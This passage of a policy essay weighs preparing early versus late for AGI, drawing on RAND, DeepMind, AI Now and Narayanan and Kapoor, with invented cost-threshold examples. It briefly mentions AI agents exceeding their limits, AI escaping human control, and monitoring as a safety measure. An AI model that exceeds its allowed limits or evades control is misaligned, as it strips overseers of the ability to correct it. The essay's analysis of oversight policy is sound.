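Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for changes that would look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about the end of humanity.

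This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract the public from bias and job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. A parliamentary committee may have time for a hearing on only one risk, even if its members worry about both. Officials have also heard such warnings for years, whereas participants read five headlines once. The second study measured support for AI policies, which is closer to what the critics mean, but the paper's analysis of distraction doesn't use those answers.

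A better test would compare hearings, staff and enforcement budgets before and after talk of AGI became common. The British summit shows that fear of powerful AI can shape an agenda, but without that fear ministers might have held no summit at all, rather than one on privacy.

### Power and exemptions for AI companies

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), an AI Now Institute report on the AI industry, makes the fullest version of the complaint about power. In its chapter on AGI, it argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to the companies that already have the most data and computing power. If more of both leads to AGI, investors should back the companies that are furthest ahead, and those companies would become even more powerful if they succeeded.

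The chapter also argues that talk of AGI does a less familiar harm by changing who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. If AGI is about to transform every occupation, the engineers who build it can seem to know more about the future of nursing than nurses do. The institute's cautionary example is a *Nature* paper claiming that a laboratory run by AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for failing to recognise systematic errors. The example illustrates why specialists matter, but it has less to do with AGI because the laboratory was a tool for one job.

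In November 2025 the AI Now Institute (2025) said that AI companies were already receiving "fast-tracked infrastructure, guaranteed contracts & regulatory exemptions". It also published a report by Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra on how governments were undermining nuclear regulation to power AI. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, another chapter of the institute's report, describes a "total reversal" in the American government's attitude to regulating AI and growing reluctance to regulate in the EU.

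If a government weakens a reactor's safety review, people living nearby bear the risk whatever the reason. But the critics' premise holds only if AGI is the reason. Officials who want electricity for data centres would have the same motive if the data centres only ran chatbots and video services. The institute could reply that investors would never have paid for so many data centres without the promise of AGI. That is plausible, and could be checked against what companies told their lenders and shareholders. Because of that promise, the largest companies also have duties that smaller ones don't, such as those in the European and Californian laws on frontier models.

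The clearest case of planning for AGI too early would be a government that cut research grants because it expected AGI to make the discoveries. The institute suggests that expecting AGI soon leads to such cuts, but it doesn't cite a government that has given this reason for one.

### The race with China and the neglect of ordinary AI

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that Washington is preparing for a short race with China when the competition will be long. According to the essay, Altman told Trump days before the inauguration that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. Senator Richard Blumenthal had already called AGI "here and now" at a hearing in September 2024, where he said the latest prediction was one to three years.

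A sprint to build AGI makes sense if there is a finish line and the winner takes everything. The essay casts doubt on both conditions. Researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line is, and earlier technologies had no single winner. Nicolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that led because of better production. China aims for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027. The essay recommends that the United States train public employees to use AI, modernise government data systems and spend billions of dollars buying AI that already works.

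Ford's success shows that a latecomer can profit from somebody else's invention, but it doesn't rebut the main argument for racing to build AGI. People who want to race expect that AGI, unlike an engine, could improve itself, so the leader would pull further ahead before anyone could copy it. The history of cars can't show whether that would happen, because it depends on what automated AI research can achieve.

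The essay's argument about neglect is also unconvincing. It cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production, but it attributes the failures to ordinary causes, such as AI that doesn't fit a company's systems or the problem it is supposed to solve. Those causes would remain even if officials had no interest in AGI. To show that the race is to blame, the essay would need to name a training programme or a purchase that officials gave up to fund the race. It doesn't, and it admits that chip factories, power stations and research funding serve both aims.

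A stronger point is that the race itself is dangerous. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a strategy of maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips to China. This strategy follows from the belief that whoever builds AGI first wins for good. He accepts that the competition is real, but thinks that a strategy built on this belief could produce outcomes far worse than the threat. If each government thinks the other is about to win permanently, neither will feel able to stop for a safety test. In *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. A belief that the race will end soon would tend to settle the conflict in favour of speed.

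The papers collected in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) differ on whether the worst risks come from the race to AGI or from the uncertain period before AGI. If the race is the greater danger, a government that speeds up in response to an early forecast makes the loss it fears more likely.

Companies have encouraged the idea of a race. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By November 2026, Wang was warning that people could lose control of superintelligence.

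Marcus blames people who gave such warnings earlier. His main example is a dispute over military contracts. He says Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because people had told the government that this technology would decide the country's fate. He fears that armies will now rely on unreliable systems in war, and that nobody will listen to warnings when real AGI approaches.

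Armies wanted surveillance and drones long before anyone promised them AGI, so this explanation, offered only with a "perhaps", needs more support. It also combines two different mistakes, expecting AGI too soon and overrating present systems. A general can expect AGI by 2028 and still know that current systems invent facts. Using unreliable AI in war comes from overrating present systems, which people with no opinion about AGI can also do. Marcus himself wants society to prepare, and says that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

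### The argument for preparing early

Chapter 6 of RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators might issue contradictory rules in a panic, and countries with better plans might take the lead. If governments prepare in the 2020s and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for technical staff, better tests and ways of monitoring AI, all of which are useful anyway. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

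The case against giving short timelines too much weight is that preparation takes money and attention, and that bad rules do damage that is hard to see. Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies use to deal with complicated rules. Limits on open models, whose files anyone can download and modify, could leave a few laboratories in control. Rules could also stop hospitals or banks from using AI to defend their computers. Officials can easily underrate this damage compared with a vivid disaster, because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. If a possible catastrophe justifies one more precaution, it can also be used to justify the next.

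Somebody could accept every sentence of both cases, because the first is about staff, tests and monitoring, which restrict nobody, and the second is mostly about regulation. RAND's review draws a similar distinction. It wants governments to make investments that are useful in every scenario and to be open about which policies depend on a date. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it isn't. The timing should also differ by subject:

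- Security measures should follow what AI systems can demonstrably do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments have to build the means of delivering it beforehand.

Preparing too late for job losses would probably hurt the most people. A government can increase unemployment benefits quickly only if it has the money and a working payment system, and either can take years of legislation and administration. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a year or two, retraining might not help much, because there might be no comparable jobs to train for.

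To avoid planning too late, the review suggests agreeing on signs that would make officials reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But the review also warns against tying such signs to a fixed response, since AI has passed professional exams and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. That history could also support fixed responses, because officials who promise only to reconsider may end up doing nothing. The signs also need careful definitions, because research that Claude "leads" under supervision, for example, may not count as substantially automated.

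Preparation is probably most valuable if AGI arrives neither very soon nor decades from now. According to the review, most of its own proposals would come too late to matter under the shortest timelines. A testing institute that takes four years to build won't help if AGI arrives in two, and there is no hurry to build it if AGI arrives in 2060. The review cites short timelines as a reason to start immediately on whatever can be done quickly.

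### Preparing without a date

Google DeepMind has a version of the argument that doesn't need AGI to be likely. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define AGI by level 4 of the DeepMind scale, the top 1% of skilled adults. They are highly uncertain about when it will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nobody can rule out very powerful AI by 2030.
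2. Some of the harm it could do is so severe that people can't wait to observe it before they act.
3. Some safety measures can be added to existing systems at short notice, while others need many years of research.

Therefore a developer should make sure that it has the quick measures ready.

They call these "anytime" measures. Examples include monitoring a model's behavior, limiting the tools it can use, and training it to refuse dangerous requests.

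The evidence for the premise about dates is how badly people forecast technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Because forecasts can be too cautious or far too bold, a plan for AGI should work for a wide range of arrival dates.

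Shah and colleagues accept that people who act before the evidence is clear may prepare measures that turn out to be useless or disproportionate. To reduce this risk, they deal now only with dangers that foreseeable AI could create and postpone the rest, including superintelligence. This approach depends on an assumption they call approximate continuity, that AI won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, people should be able to see new dangers before they arrive.

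That assumption helps a laboratory more than it helps a government. Shah and colleagues say that progress could be continuous and still very fast in calendar time, if AI speeds up research. A laboratory could test its model at each of ten small steps, but if all ten happened in six months, a parliament would still be debating the first. Few laws are "anytime" measures. The nearest equivalent is probably a power that a legislature grants in advance, with conditions for using it.

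The paper also comes from a company that wants to build AGI, and it assumes that development will continue. But its argument for having safeguards ready is hard to fault. Better monitoring and tighter access controls would have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no AGI.

### A decision with invented numbers

The disagreement becomes clearer with a little arithmetic. Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs C. If AGI comes soon, the measure averts a loss L. If AGI doesn't come soon, it does side-damage D, for example by driving small companies out of business. Let p be the probability that AGI comes soon. The measure pays, on average, when

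p × L > C + (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose C is £1 billion and L is £20 billion. A team that studies new models restricts nobody, so D is 0. The threshold is 1/20, which means the team is worth funding if the chance of early AGI is above 5%. Requiring a licence for every large model costs the same but does £4 billion of side-damage, so its threshold is 5/24, or about 21%.

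Forecasts of the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 range from below 20% to almost 50%, depending mostly on the definition of AGI. The licence is therefore worthwhile only under the looser definitions, while the team is worthwhile over most of the range.

Suppose the team also finds flaws in existing systems, work worth 2 even if AGI never comes. That is more than the team costs, so the team is worth funding at any probability of AGI, including zero. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible should want the team as much as someone who expects AGI next year, though perhaps less urgently.

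The result for the licence depends heavily on L, which nobody knows:

| Loss averted if AGI comes soon (L) | Threshold without side-damage | Threshold with side-damage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 56% |
| 20 | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Two ministers could agree that the chance of early AGI is 10% and still disagree about the licence, because one expects early AGI to cause a bad recession and the other expects it to cause a catastrophe. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle their disagreement. The bottom row gives a numerical example of the worry about endless precaution, since a large enough L will justify almost any precaution.

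### What the formula leaves out

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. The size of a policy's effect is also uncertain, and a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. People disagree on moral grounds about how bad some outcomes would be. And when a government restricts freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, the harm is hard to express in pounds.

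They are right that the formula can't produce a trustworthy answer from numbers like these. But a minister still has to approve or refuse the licence, and either choice implies a view about whether the danger is large enough to justify refusing. The formula is useful for working out what someone would have to believe to make either choice. It also leads to nearly the same advice as theirs, which is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

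The formula also assumes that the measure works. If the licence has only a 10% chance of preventing the loss, the 20 falls to 2 and the threshold rises from 21% to 83%.

It treats p as fixed, although policy can change p. RAND's review points out that forecasts shape what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and then became a target that the whole industry planned around. A government that announces a race to AGI may make AGI arrive sooner and so bring about the loss it wanted to avert.

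The formula compares only adopting the licence now with never adopting it, but a government can often wait. Suppose the chance of early AGI is 25%, so that adopting the licence now gains 1 on average, and a perfect test will reveal in a year whether AGI is close. If a licence adopted next year would still avert 15 of the 20, waiting is better, with an average gain of 0.25 × (15 − 1) = 3.5, because the government adopts the licence only if it needs it. If the delayed licence would avert only 4, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.75, which is slightly worse than the gain of 1 from acting now.

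Irreversible choices need extra care. A government can repeal a licensing requirement, but that won't bring back the companies the requirement destroyed. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo a catastrophe. Supporters and opponents of early regulation can therefore both appeal to irreversibility, and the argument favours whichever side would keep more options open.

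### The options governments have

The values of C, D and L are not given for real measures, but it is often possible to tell whether a measure would be worth having if AGI did not arrive early.

| Option | Value if AGI is decades away | Main cost or side-damage | Does it need an early date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows how present systems fail | Paperwork | No |
| Evaluation capacity | Shows what present systems can do | Skilled staff and secure access | No |
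| General resilience | Protects against many kinds of shock | Public money | No |
| Open models and more competition | Weakens monopolies and helps defenders | Makes a superintelligence harder to control | No; it works best if AGI is late |
| Restricted access to models | Keeps some dangerous skills from criminals | Keeps them from defenders and researchers too | Only if the restriction is broad |
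| Ban on superintelligence | Very little | The limits on research needed to enforce it | Mostly |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting. A legal duty to report would fill some of that gap. It would also improve later decisions, since a government that knows how often AI agents exceed their limits can better judge the risk from stronger ones.

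Evaluation capacity means having people outside the companies who can test the newest models. It is worth building early because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Evaluators therefore need access before release. They also need steady funding, because developers often master a leading test within two years and, according to RAND's review, annual assessments would be too slow if progress speeds up. Good tests also make it safer to postpone other measures, as in the example of the licence.

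Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups and think people with very different expectations of AI could agree on three of them. The first protects society in general, for instance through a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and institutions through more research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third consists of direct defences such as early-warning systems, reporting duties and whistleblower protection. They seem right about this, because none of the three requires a belief about AGI.

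The fourth group includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend them for now, with readiness to change course. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing an open model brings a benefit of 5 if AGI is late and a loss of 20 if it is early. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI is below 20%. This is the reverse of the licence, so policies can rely on AGI being far away as well as on it being near. Readiness to change course also helps less here than elsewhere, because the government can't undo a release, although it can prevent further ones.

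The two camps disagree most clearly about restricting access to AI models. Shah and colleagues would limit models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They say the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and enforcement would have to become ever harsher as building it gets cheaper. They also argue that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. For biological weapons, they would rather control the dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not a terrorist uses AI.

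A narrow restriction can be justified despite these objections. A company that lets only vetted security firms use a model's hacking skills still gives some defenders what they need, and the threat from existing criminals is enough to justify the restriction. Requiring a licence for all large models is much harder to justify unless AGI is expected soon. Shah and colleagues also admit that blocking access works only while dangerous capabilities come from a few central developers. If people could assemble those capabilities from parts that are easy to copy, the restriction would fail no matter when AGI arrived.

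The case for a ban on superintelligence rests almost entirely on the harm that could come from acting too late. In the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti called for an international treaty, arguing that AI could soon escape human control and wipe out humanity. A reply in the same magazine argues that a ban could also lead to deaths, because an AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or help with climate change and failing power grids. The reply adds that computers have helped to write programs for decades, and that nearly every real process of improvement reaches a limit.

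The point about vaccines is a good argument against a ban on advanced AI in general, but a weaker one against a ban on superintelligence alone, because a specialised system might design the vaccine. AI improvement probably stops somewhere, but the limit could be far above human ability. The reply accepts that independent experts should test and approve at least the more powerful systems, so it isn't an argument for leaving the companies alone.

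If superintelligence were decades away, a ban on it would do almost no harm by itself, since nobody could break it. The harm would come from enforcement. To stop a company from building superintelligence by accident, governments would have to limit the research that leads to it, inspect data centres and decide which present models are too close. They would also need China and the United States to agree. If agreement is unlikely, the threshold rises steeply, as it did for the licence that worked one time in ten. Supporters can answer that the ban is meant to prevent everyone's death, which brings the threshold back down. The dispute over a ban is therefore as much about whether extinction is a real possibility and whether a treaty could hold as about when AGI arrives.
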